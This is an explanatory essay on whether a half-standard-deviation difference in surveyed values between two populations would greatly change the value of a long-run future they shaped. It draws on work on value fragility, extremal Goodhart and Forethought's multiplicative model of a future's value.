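# How much a difference in values between two populations changes the value of the long-run future

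## From a survey result to the value of a future

Surveys that ask the same questions in different countries show that populations differ, on average, in how much weight they give to religion, family, personal freedom or the welfare of animals, though their answers usually overlap a good deal. In ordinary politics these differences are one influence among many. They could matter far more if one population's values came to shape the very long run, the thousands or millions of years in which people or their successors may settle other planets, create new kinds of minds and have much more wealth than exists today. Philosophers disagree about how much the value of that future would depend on whose values shaped it. Some think even a slight difference in values could mean losing nearly everything worth having, while others think the values humans share would settle most of the outcome.

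Suppose a survey asks people in two populations, A and B, how much animal welfare should count against human convenience, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average answer is 6 in A and 5 in B, and within each population individual answers typically fall about 2 points from the average. A then comes to shape the long-run future, perhaps because its institutions spread across the world and later beyond it. How much better or worse is that future than if B had shaped it?

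### What half a standard deviation means

Psychologists usually report a gap like this as a standardized difference, or Cohen's d. This is the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individuals within a group). Here d is (6 − 5) / 2, or 0.5, by convention a medium-sized effect.

If the answers in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, d fixes how far the groups overlap. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, give the conversions, in which Φ(x) stands for the share of a standard bell curve lying below x:

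- Overlap of the two distributions = 2Φ(−|d|/2)
- Chance that a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower group = Φ(|d|/√2)

For d = 0.5, the overlap is about 80%, and a random member of the higher group has about a 64% chance of outscoring a random member of the lower group, where 50% would mean no difference. Palena and Caso (2021), in *Investigative Interviewing Research*, work through the same case and add that the average member of the higher group outscores about 69% of the lower group. Someone who guessed a stranger's population from this one answer would therefore often be wrong.

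Surveys have found real gaps of this size. In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) compared Americans' and Yemenis' trust in science, using responses to an international survey. Yemenis trusted science more, with d = 0.51, and the two groups shared 80% of their responses. Both groups also trusted science a great deal. d alone doesn't show this, because it measures the gap relative to the spread of individual answers and ignores the length of the scale. If answers in A and B typically fell only 1 point from their own population's average, the same one-point gap would give d = 1.

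The conversions can also mislead when the spreads differ. Perugini and colleagues simulated several pairs of populations, including one in which the averages are equal but one standard deviation is five times the other. For that pair, d is zero, yet the two curves share only about 35% of their area. The more varied population has many more people at both extremes, which a comparison of averages doesn't show.

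### The steps between the number and the outcome

A figure of 0.5 describes answers to a question. Several things have to happen before it makes any difference to the value of a future:

1. The survey measures a gap between the two populations.
2. Some gap remains, larger or smaller, between their values on reflection.
3. Each population, if it had control, would actually pursue certain goals.
4. The pursuit of those goals produces a world.
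5. Someone scores that world by some standard.

Nothing guarantees that a small gap at the start stays small, or that it survives at all.

Values on reflection are what a person or group would endorse after learning the facts, removing errors and thinking for as long as needed. Part of a measured gap may disappear after such reflection. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and who agree once they know what the consequences are. Similarly, B might care less about animals than A because more people in B doubt that animals feel much pain. But reflection could also widen a gap. The essay compares people today to walkers who have gone ten metres from a shared starting point. They are still close together, but slightly different headings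 would put them far apart after a hundred miles. The idea of reflection is also imprecise, since people may disagree about which experiences would improve their judgement and which would merely change it.

What people pursue can also differ from what they would endorse. Forethought notes that a person might suspect that endless ethical reflection would leave them unable to justify favouring their partner over a stranger, and still buy their partner a birthday present. For a whole population, the outcome depends heavily on how it makes decisions. If people supported a policy whenever they answered above 5.5 on the animal question, midway between the two averages, about 60% of A and 40% of B would support it. Under majority rule, the half-standard-deviation gap would reverse the decision. If instead every citizen controlled an equal share of resources and spent it on their own view, the same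 gap would redirect about a fifth of the total.

Rulers may not act on the public's values. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* (OscarD, 2025) points out that Taiwan shares a cultural heritage with mainland China but is much more liberal and pluralistic, and infers that the Communist Party's system of government explains more of the difference than "Chinese values" do. This is a single comparison, and Taiwan differs from the mainland in other ways, but it is a reason not to judge a state's goals by a survey of its citizens.

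How closely the future fits anyone's goals depends on how much power is used to pursue them. Strong optimization means using great power and resources to push the world as far as possible towards one set of goals. People with quite different ideas of a good life can all support milder efforts, such as building clinics. But Forethought argues that if people could design minds and lives from scratch, those who care only about pleasant experience would start to build very different things from those who care about satisfied preferences. Competition between groups, false beliefs about the facts or an early and irreversible mistake might instead lead to a future that matches nobody's goals. In that case the gap between A and B would hardly affect the outcome.

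### Who keeps the score

The evaluator is the person or moral view whose standards are used to score a future. It could be a member of A, a member of B, an outsider whose values match neither, or a moral truth, if there is one, that holds whatever anyone prefers. The question "how much worse would the future be?" has no answer until someone chooses an evaluator, because members of A and B may each prefer the future their own population would build, even if they understand each other's preferences correctly.

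An individual evaluator also differs from the average of their population. With d = 0.5, two random members of A differ on the animal question by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while a random member of A and a random member of B differ by 1.20, only about 6% more. An evaluator in A therefore has nearly as much to fear from rule by a typical stranger in A as from rule by one in B, at least where a single person would rule. The populations' averages matter more where majorities rule.

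Theories about the nature of morality affect the choice of evaluator. On the simplest subjectivist view that Forethought discusses, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it, so each person scores outcomes by their present preferences. A more refined subjectivist scores them by what an idealized version of themselves would prefer, that is, by their values on reflection. A moral realist holds that there is a correct standard independent of anyone's preferences. Forethought expects that such a standard, if it exists, would strike most people as very weird, in which case A and B might both be far from it.

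Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* offers a unit for scoring futures, based on gambles. Near-term extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1, where "best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is worth p if the evaluator is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a chance p of the best feasible future and 1 − p of extinction. Its lost value, the share of the best feasible value that it fails to reach, is 1 − p. For example, if an evaluator would give up A's future for the gamble only if the chance of the best feasible future were above 70%, then A's future loses 30% by that evaluator's standard. A future that the evaluator thinks is worse than extinction loses more than 100%.

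On this scale, Forethought calls a future "near-best" if it loses at most 10% and "mostly-great" if it loses at most half. A future full of happy people might still lose 60% because something far better was possible. Under some moral views, value can't be quantified this way.

How much the choice between A and B matters depends on the difference in value between their futures, as judged by the same evaluator. That difference can be small even when both futures lose most of the achievable value. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, William MacAskill suggests that, if humanity survives this century, one should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones. Suppose that, by some evaluator's standards, A's future would be 8% as good as the best and B's 7%. Both would lose more than 90% of the achievable value, but choosing A over B would gain one percentage point.

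### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who worry about advanced AI often argue that a powerful system with slightly wrong values would produce a future worth almost nothing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asked why the same reasoning should not apply between one human and another. Carlsmith has also separated three claims that such reasoning tends to blend:

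- **Value fragility:** if two agents have slightly different values on reflection, a future strongly optimized for the values of one will by default be quite low in value by the standards of the other.
- **Extremely non-convergent reflection:** if two agents start with slightly different preferences, desires and ethical convictions, they will end up with at least somewhat different values on reflection.
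- **Real-world divergence:** if two agents start with slightly different preferences, desires and convictions, a future strongly optimized for what one of them would value on reflection will by default be quite low in value by the standards of the other.

Real-world divergence follows if value fragility and extremely non-convergent reflection both hold. But either of those can hold without the other. Applied to A and B, with a member of B as evaluator and A in control, the combinations look like this:

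| | A and B reach different values on reflection | A and B reach the same values on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Value fragility is true** | Real-world divergence: A's optimized future is worth little to B | A's optimized future is also what B would want on reflection |
| **Value fragility is false** | A's future is not B's ideal, but B still finds it good | B would be content with A's future, and with many others |

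An example for the top right cell is a case where everyone in A and B would eventually agree on one exact account of happiness. A future built around a slightly different account might be worthless to all of them, but neither population would build it. An example for the bottom left cell is a case where A would always give animals somewhat more weight than B, and both would fill the future with happy people and happy animals in slightly different proportions. Each could regard the other's future as 95% as good as its own.

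The comforting result at the top right depends on A reflecting and then acting on what it concludes. If A skips the reflection and strongly optimizes for its present values, B could lose nearly everything, even though the two populations would have agreed after reflection. Carlsmith therefore asks separately whether powerful agents will pursue the values they would hold on reflection and whether they will optimize so strongly at all.

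Fragility can also run in only one direction. Someone who wants only some wilderness to survive would be satisfied if every planet were wilderness, but someone who wants every planet to be wilderness would be very disappointed by a single nature reserve. So the loss to B when A is in control may be quite different from the loss to A when B is in control.

### The main positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals that inherit human morality in detail shape it. Carlsmith explores a more radical view that extends this claim to small differences in values among humans. Forethought defends the related view that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the attainable value, so a rich, free and peaceful society could still miss it. Forethought opposes the "easygoing" view that abundance and individual freedom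 are enough to make a future mostly great. Others think that what humans have in common would decide most of the outcome, and Carlsmith, despite raising the worry, expects that a great many people would produce futures far better than a worthless one. Believers in convergence think enough reflection would bring different populations to the same values, which Carlsmith calls a strong empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. According to Forethought, groups that never agree might still each get most of what they want by trading, for instance with one keeping the Milky Way and the other taking the remaining galaxies.

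## The view that small differences in values lead to very different futures

The claim that a small error in values could eliminate nearly all of the future's value began as a worry about machines. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group now concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a strange and wonderful future has to come from someone who wants one, and that only some humans do. He was answering people who were relaxed about what might replace humanity because they thought a galaxy full of intelligent beings, however unlike us, would surely find something worthwhile to do. Yudkowsky would welcome such a galaxy but doesn't expect it by default. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips, the standard example in this literature of a powerful agent with a pointless aim, would never consider whether a more interesting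 universe was possible.

### Three futures with one thing missing

Each of Yudkowsky's examples starts with a mind that has almost all of human values but lacks one part. A mind without boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, would find the best experience it could and replay it until the end of time. A mind that wanted the feelings humans enjoy, but didn't care whether anything real lay behind them, would feel that it had made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend when none of this had happened. A mind that gave no weight to conscious experience might make real discoveries forever with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether that is possible.

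Yudkowsky regards all these futures as close to worthless. He concludes that losing any one of several parts of human values would ruin the whole, though losing some other parts would not. On this view, value is more like a product than a sum, because a single factor of zero makes the whole product zero.

Yudkowsky argues that even a brilliant mind wouldn't see endless repetition as a mistake, because it is a mistake only by a standard that this mind doesn't hold. He also doesn't expect every successful mind to develop boredom just because exploring is useful. An efficient agent explores while exploring is useful, then spends the rest of its time on the best option it has found. Humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky attributes to an accident of evolution. The essay doesn't try to prove all of this, and he estimates that the full case depends on three-quarters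 of the posts he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

The examples prove little by themselves about two human populations, because most people in both A and B get bored and prefer real friends to imaginary ones. The worry applies to them only if a slight difference in values can do as much damage as a missing value. Yudkowsky has at times suggested that it can. Carlsmith quotes his remark that if you took an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it, the value of what an AI built from it would fall rapidly.

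### Extremal Goodhart

The closest thing to a general argument for this view that Carlsmith has found comes from work on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize hard for the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and the difference between two of them matters a great deal here.

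Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, the cases with the highest scores owe part of their success to lucky errors, so they will be worse than their scores suggest, though still good. Suppose A and B each rate a million possible futures, their ratings follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.9. A's favourite will be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average on A's ratings and, on average, about 4.4 above it on B's. B's own favourite would reach 4.9, so B gets nine-tenths of the possible improvement over the average future. The proportion would be the same if they had rated a billion futures.

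Extremal Goodhart is more serious. Here the extreme cases differ so much from the ordinary ones that the link between measure and goal fails. Carlsmith sketches, with the warning that the sketch is imprecise, how this could support fragility. With A in control and B as the evaluator, the steps are:

1. A and B have similar values, but not identical ones.
2. Among the choices people have faced so far, the options that A ranks highly are mostly ones that B ranks highly too.
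3. Great power gives A a far larger set of options, including arrangements of minds and matter that nobody has ever seen.
4. Across that larger set, A's rankings and B's no longer correlate. **(This is the step that needs proof.)**
5. Learning that a future is the best possible by A's values therefore tells B nothing about how good it is by B's. B should expect no more from it than from an arrangement of matter picked at random.
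6. To B, a random arrangement of matter, such as a cloud of dust or gas, is worth close to nothing.
7. So B should expect A's ideal future to be worth close to nothing.

The argument requires the correlation to disappear entirely. If a correlation of even 0.1 remained among the million futures, B would on average rate A's favourite about half a standard deviation above the average future.

Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons the correlation might break. People may have learned a simplified rule that fits the ordinary range but leaves out terms that become large only outside it. Or the world may work differently at the extremes. For example, wind speed changes with height in one way near the ground and in another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so even careful measurements of the lower air would lead to wrong predictions for the air above.

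An undetectable difference in values could become decisive later. For example, let x stand for how far a society has gone in replacing ordinary life with designed pleasure. Suppose population A values a society at x and population B values it at x − x³/10,000. Up to x = 10, their valuations never differ by more than 1%. But B's valuation peaks near x = 58, falls to zero at x = 100 and reaches −600 at x = 200, where A's is 200. If no society has yet gone beyond x = 10, A and B could have lived together for centuries without discovering that they disagreed.

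It is just as easy to write down valuations that stay in proportion however large x gets, such as x and 0.99x. A breakdown is mathematically possible, but that doesn't make it likely, and Carlsmith says that defenders of the argument need to explain much more about when and why it would happen. One common explanation is that if A ignores something B cares about, and can gain even slightly by pushing it to an extreme, A will do so, much as a factory owner who cares only about output will pollute the river. This is persuasive where A gives that thing no weight, which is the missing-part case again, but less persuasive where A gives it only somewhat less weight than B does.

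### The same argument between people

These steps aren't specific to machines and have no obvious limit on the differences in values they cover, so Carlsmith could apply them to humans in *An even deeper atheism*. Humans have similar bodies, genes and brain structure, and similar ways of learning a culture. Carlsmith grants this but replies that nobody has yet shown these similarities to be enough to exempt humans from the argument.

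Some people endorse futures that Yudkowsky presents as disasters. Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with repeating the best possible experience forever, or with blissful lives inside a machine that simulates the world. He also knows a few people who think consciousness matters much less than Yudkowsky thinks it does. If they would keep these views on reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards, giving them control of the universe would be no safer than giving it to the paperclip maker.

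Slate Star Codex's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, offers an explanation of how people who get along well today could want very different things. It starts with happiness. When people rate their lives from 0 to 10, the Scandinavian countries come out happiest. Latin America comes first when people are asked how much positive emotion they feel, and Africa when they are asked how meaningful their lives are. Alexander suggests that children learn the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, and that these cases don't settle which of these things the word means. Two people can therefore have slightly different concepts of happiness and still agree on 99.9% of the questions that come up. For example, both will say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and they will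 disagree only when asked to compare Costa Rica with Finland.

Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who see morality as a set of rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, because a moral system has to fit such cases to seem plausible. But these systems recommend very different futures when taken to extremes. In Alexander's deliberately absurd examples, the utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer has everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares this to the Bay Area's rail network, where several lines share the same track through San Francisco and under the bay. It doesn't matter which train you take as far as West Oakland, but after that the lines separate, and the red and green lines end on opposite sides of the map.

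Before turning to the rail map, Alexander used the fact that the person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arm (regressional Goodhart). He conceded that this comparison was too weak, because people with a great grip still have pretty good arms, whereas a religious believer would regard a universe of drugged nervous tissue as an abomination, not a close second. But Alexander chose extreme examples, which make it easy to imagine the correlation breaking down without showing that it does for most pairs of people.

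If Alexander is right, moral systems agree in familiar situations, which are the ones surveys mainly ask about. Surveys could therefore miss most of the differences that matter, and a small standardized difference between A and B would be weak evidence that their ideal futures are close. A large gap in attitudes to divorce, meanwhile, may have no bearing on what either population would do with a galaxy.

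*Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, a page by the research project AI Impacts, makes the same point with the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. If they had far more power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient pleasure-producing systems that know nothing of the real world, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each could see the other's future as a radical loss, unless long reflection led them to agree.

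Carlsmith gives a more striking example, because the two groups share much more than their genes. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. Negative utilitarians care about reducing suffering, and the strictest care about nothing else. The two groups think in similar ways, belong to the same blogging communities, and would presumably support the same hospital. With unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would seek a universe of bliss and the negative utilitarians an empty one. A classical utilitarian would think the empty universe had lost everything of value, but a strict negative utilitarian should find a universe of unbroken bliss as good as an empty one, since neither contains any suffering.

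Carlsmith then asks what would stop the classical utilitarians from splitting again. Each might settle on a slightly different account of the best kind of pleasure and regard a universe built around anyone else's account as a waste.

Selfishness can set people against each other even when a survey would detect no difference between them. Bob and Sally may both answer that family comes first, but each means their own. The standardized difference between two populations on that question could be zero while their interests were directly opposed. Selfish wants may fade on reflection, or be easy to satisfy in a rich enough world, but Carlsmith treats these as further assumptions that need their own evidence.

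Yudkowsky's account of reflection does not easily resolve this problem. He argues that false beliefs get corrected because predictions based on them fail, but that nothing corrects a choice of ultimate goals in the same way. Many different sets of goals are internally consistent, so an AI that made its values consistent could end up with almost any of them. Carlsmith asks which part of this doesn't apply to humans. Human motives are also messy and only partly connected, and different people start reflecting from different values.

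Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that each person can trust only their present self. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might change someone's values slightly, and then their future self could not be trusted with power. Carlsmith calls this outlook a "yet-deeper atheism" because it withdraws trust from everyone else. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky holds it. Anyone who finds it absurd has to reject or qualify one of its premises, or add a factual claim, such as that people's values would converge. Carlsmith doesn't think that is difficult, but any reason to exempt humans from the argument may also apply to some machines.

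### Objections

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a part of human values entirely, and so reveal little about what happens when a part only shifts. By the same reasoning, one could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but programs that learn from large numbers of photographs almost never do. Grace doesn't know how to describe a slight difference between two sets of human values that would be catastrophic, and asks whether it would be a disaster if a slightly different concept of justice prevailed across the cosmos, or if satisfaction counted for a little more relative to joy.

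The simplest case supports Grace's view. Suppose A values a galaxy of joy at 51 and a galaxy of satisfaction at 49, while B values them the other way round. A would fill every galaxy with joy and B would fill every galaxy with satisfaction, so their futures would have nothing in common. Yet B would value A's future at 49 for every 51 attainable, a loss of only about 4%. Larger losses require other conditions, which formal models can state more exactly.

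Defenders of fragility reply that drawing typical faces is different from searching for the most face-like image possible. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition system, they often get patterns of noise. This is a fair reply about machines that learn human values from examples, but it is weaker for A and B, since neither population learned its values by imitating the other's.

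A better reply is that some individuals lack whole parts of human values that others have, as with Carlsmith's friends who see no need for contact with reality. But populations rarely differ in this way. When their averages differ by half a standard deviation, both populations usually still contain people at every point on the scale. Grace's objection is therefore stronger when a population governs than when one of its members does.

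Grace adds that one person's values may cover a range of possibilities, because the same person could reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. Strict fragility would then imply that people should dread many of the conclusions they might have reached.

The argument has another weak point: it assumes that the evaluator finds a random arrangement of matter worthless compared with what was possible. Carlsmith notes that some values mainly concern what should not exist. Someone whose main aim is to prevent suffering would have little objection to a universe of paperclips or rocks. But this objection applies only to evaluators with such values, and most people also want some good things to exist and would count their absence as a loss. The objection also fails if A wants something that B abhors, such as harsh punishment for wrongdoers, because A's future would then contain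 far more of it than a random one.

Future agents may also not optimize hard enough for small differences in values to matter. Grace observes that no physical system can fully maximize anything, because the calculations are too hard. The possible systems Grace describes range from an ordinary thermostat to one that also controls the windows and, near the far end, a system that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. People often prefer systems that optimize less. For instance, employers would often rather have staff who predictably follow rules than staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

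Carlsmith challenges this objection by asking why anyone who thinks a future is good would settle for less of it. Even mild optimization is also enough to do harm when goals are far apart, since a paperclip maker that put in little effort still wouldn't build anything humans want. But for people with similar values, the argument seems to need extreme optimization. A utilitarian who wants to maximize total welfare and one who wants to maximize average welfare would probably agree on most policies until they could create new people at will. Doubts about strong optimization therefore weaken the case for fragility between A and B more than between humans and a very alien machine.

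In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the researcher Matthew Barnett applies the argument to ordinary population growth. Every birth adds someone whose values differ from yours and reduces your share of the world's power. If powerful strangers with other values are bad for you, you should wish that the Earth held 800 million people instead of 8 billion. Barnett doubts that the smaller population would be better even from a selfish point of view, and concludes that an argument implying it would be must contain a mistake.

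The comparison shows that having a smaller share of power isn't necessarily a loss. Strangers trade with you and invent things, and most of them wish you no harm. But none of them can rearrange the galaxy, so population growth is evidence about conditions in which Alexander expects everyone to agree. Barnett accepts that bad treatment would be unsurprising if every powerful entity were indifferent to you. The dispute is over how much of today's comfort would survive if someone no longer needed to trade, and population growth offers little evidence about that.

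Carlsmith makes this case but doesn't believe most of it about humans, and expects many of them both to leave other people alive and to make the future a good place to live. Carlsmith also imagines the ideal futures that various people might choose on reflection, and would not be surprised to find many of them pretty great. One reason is that many people care to some extent about others getting what they want. If person A gives even modest weight to how things go by person B's standards, A's efforts will also promote B's values, at least where a modest share can satisfy B. Carlsmith makes clear that this is an impression, not a demonstration. The opposing view hasn't been demonstrated either.

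### Several powers instead of one

The argument so far is based on the assumption that one agent controls everything, which Carlsmith thinks is the source of much of the fear. Anyone, human or not, would be frightening if they became dictator of the reachable universe and rebuilt all of it to a single plan. People have never shared one set of goals, and they can live together partly because laws, rivals and limits on power keep any one of them from gaining total control.

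Dividing power among many agents could clearly make the future safer for an evaluator who is one of them. Carlsmith considers a harder case, in which many agents with slightly different values share power and none of them has exactly the evaluator's values. These agents might divide the universe and each optimize their own part. If value is fragile, every part would then be worthless to the evaluator. Carlsmith illustrates this with agents that make staples and thumbtacks alongside one that makes paperclips. Or the agents might agree to pursue one combined goal, and the evaluator would then face what amounts to a single agent with slightly wrong values.

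Carlsmith has looked for an argument to support the common intuition that several powers would be better than one. Having more agents raises the chance that one of them shares your values, but this changes the case under discussion, and an exact match remains unlikely. Rivals might also hold each other back, so that each gets most of what it wants and nobody reaches the extremes where values diverge. Carlsmith can't think of a convincing example, and points out that "the most you can get" always depends on your options, with or without rivals. The most promising idea is that agents who must constantly deal with each other produce something healthier than a set of separate estates. Carlsmith considers this worth exploring but sees no clear reason why the result should be better by the standards of someone who has no part in it.

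For A and B, the answer depends on whether a near match is good enough. The two populations' answers overlap by about 80%, so if the future were divided among the members of A, a great many of the people controlling a part of it would have answers close to those of any typical member of B. If value isn't fragile, that should reassure the member of B a good deal. If value is fragile in the strict sense, a close match is worth nothing, and even a billion owners would help only if one of them had exactly the right values.

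## The view that a very good future is a narrow target

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare possible futures directly, rather than starting from two sets of values as Yudkowsky does. In *No Easy Eutopia*, published by Forethought, they ask what share of the futures open to humanity, assuming it survives, would be worth at least half as much as the best feasible one. They conclude that the share is very small, a view they call "no easy eutopia", where a eutopia is a near-best future. The claim concerns how likely humanity is to end up with a very good future by accident, since it assumes that people try no harder than they do today to find out what is best and bring it about.

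MacAskill and Moorhouse measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles between extinction and the best feasible future. Their view has the uncomfortable consequence that many wonderful-sounding futures would be worth less than a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. They add that someone could agree with this and still think it very wrong to take such a gamble on other people's behalf.

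### Common-sense utopia

Their test case is a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's username) compare common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuition strongly favours common-sense utopia, but they think the intuition is mistaken. That position is hard to defend when value is measured by preferences between gambles. If an evaluator had heard every argument and still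 thought the gamble worse, common-sense utopia would by definition be worth more than 10% on that evaluator's scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore need to show that few defensible moral views would support the intuition.

They begin with mistakes that the inhabitants of common-sense utopia might never notice. One concerns population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive threshold, called the critical level, and subtracts value if it is below. Suppose one future has 10 billion lives with a wellbeing of 100 each, and another has a trillion lives with a wellbeing of 2 each. The second is twice as good on the total view, but worse than having no people at all if the critical level is 3.

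Digital minds, which may one day greatly outnumber biological ones, raise another problem. If people own digital minds the way they own software today, those minds may be much worse off than they could have been. But if digital minds get full voting rights, they could soon outvote everyone else and decide how society runs, which would be a disaster on the view that human values have special importance. Forethought doesn't say which arrangement is right, only that none is safe on every reasonable view.

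The same is true of wellbeing and of space. A future built purely for bliss would be wonderful on some theories and nearly worthless on others. Giving distant galaxies to whoever reaches them first might leave almost everything to a few people, while dividing them equally among everyone might mean that many owners waste their shares. Some environmentalists would prefer most of the cosmos to stay untouched.

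Forethought also lists mistakes about equality, about how much suffering to tolerate and about how much the distant future matters. For example, if a society counts each year as 2% less important than the year before, everything more than 500 years away matters less to it than one extra day of the present. A society that doesn't discount the future would make very different plans.

No single evaluator has to worry about everything on this long list. Someone who doesn't think a larger population is better, for example, wouldn't count a small population as a loss. Many of these disputes also divide philosophers from the same country, and A and B would each contain people on every side and many more who have never considered the question.

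### Value as a product of factors

How could one mistake ruin a future that is otherwise excellent? Forethought models the value of a future as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1:

V = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

The factors might include how happy people are, how free they are and how varied their lives are. If a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, its average score is 0.78, but its value, the product of the scores, is only 0.021 because of the 0.03.

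MacAskill and Moorhouse then suppose that the factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score on each factor is 0.5, but the expected value of the product of n factors is 1/2ⁿ. With five factors, Forethought gives an expected value of about 0.03 and a best feasible value of about 0.48. Three-quarters of futures fall below 0.034. The 0.48 figure is the 99.9th percentile, but the essay defines the best feasible future by the 99.99th, which would be about 0.64. On that definition, a mostly-great future needs a product of at least 0.32, and only about 0.6% of futures reach it.

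Suppose that four of the five factors would be 0.9 whether A or B shaped the future, and that the fifth would be 0.9 under A and 0.6 under B. The products are 0.9⁵, or 0.59, for A and 0.9⁴ × 0.6, or 0.39, for B, so this one difference makes B's future worth a third less than A's. The four shared factors don't affect that ratio, but they do affect the size of the gap. If all four were 0.5, the products would be about 0.056 and 0.038. B's future would still be worth a third less than A's, but the gap would be 2 percentage points instead of 20.

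Many small differences can reduce the value of the future more than one large one. If B does 5% worse than A on each of twenty factors, its future is worth only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, as much as A's. But this requires B to do worse on all twenty. If B did 5% worse on ten and 5% better on the other ten, its future would be worth over 97% as much. If a coin toss decided which population did better on each factor, B's future would typically be worth between 80% and 125% as much as A's. Twenty disadvantages would need a common cause, such as B being less willing to correct its mistakes. They could also result from the choice of evaluator, because a member of A will probably prefer A's approach to most questions.

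Nobody has measured any of these scores. A gap of half a standard deviation on a survey could correspond to a 5% difference in a factor, a much larger difference, or none.

### Problems with the model

Forethought uses two comparisons to support treating value as a product of many factors. Wealth is distributed roughly as it would be if each person's wealth were the product of many separate advantages. Someone who has severe depression but whose life goes well in every other way may be closer to the typical level of wellbeing than to the best. The second comparison supports only a weaker claim, because a life near the middle of the range still has plenty of value.

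It is also possible to accept that a single zero would ruin everything without accepting that small shortfalls multiply. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product, has this property. An ordinary average goes further and lets the factors fully substitute for each other, so that deeper friendships could make up for less variety. The table gives the share of A's value that B's future would keep under each rule, when A scores 0.9 on every factor:

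| How the factors combine | B scores 0 on one of five | B scores 0.6 on one of five | B scores 5% less on all of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0% | 67% | 36% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 92% | 95% |
| Ordinary average | 80% | 93% | 95% |

Yudkowsky's examples of minds without boredom or consciousness correspond to the first column of figures. They give a reason to reject the ordinary average, but they don't help in choosing between the product and the geometric mean. For two human populations, neither of which is likely to score zero where the other scores 0.9, the result depends mostly on that choice.

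Independence is another doubtful assumption. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill notes that if the factors were more correlated, the expected value of the future could rise dramatically without any factor improving on average. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times the original figure, and the chance of a mostly-great future would rise from 0.6% to about 13%. This would favour a population that is good at listening to arguments and fixing errors, since those habits help with every factor. MacAskill also infers that one decision-maker could be better than many, even if that person does somewhat worse on each factor on average, because they might get everything right. He also gives several reasons for caution about helping anyone gain that sort of power.

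The model also can't represent a future worse than extinction, because no factor can fall below 0. Simply allowing negative scores doesn't fix this, since two negative scores would multiply to make a positive one. Yet one population might create such a future where another would not. If the fifth factor in the example were −0.6 under B because B created enormous suffering, B's future would be worth −0.39, and the gap between the two futures would be 98 percentage points instead of 20. Whether either population would tolerate great suffering could therefore matter more than all their differences about what makes life good.

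The number of factors matters too. In a comment on the summary by MacAskill and finm, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that if value depends on a great many factors, people will get many of them wrong whatever improvements they make, and the future will still be an extreme failure. He thinks it is better to focus on the possibility that value isn't so fragile, since far more can be gained there. MacAskill replied that this is right if there are 100 factors but may not be if there are five. The same applies to the choice between A and B. With 100 independent factors that average 0.5, the expected product is less than 10⁻³⁰, so even if A's future were ten times as good as B's, both would be almost worthless next to a perfect one.

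### Which moral views make the target narrow

The essay's other argument doesn't depend on the product model. Forethought calls a moral view "fussy" if a mostly-great future would be very unlikely by its standards (a chance below 1%, say) unless people deliberately aimed for the best, and "easygoing" if such a future would be fairly likely. Whether a view is fussy or easygoing depends largely on how it takes value to grow with resources.

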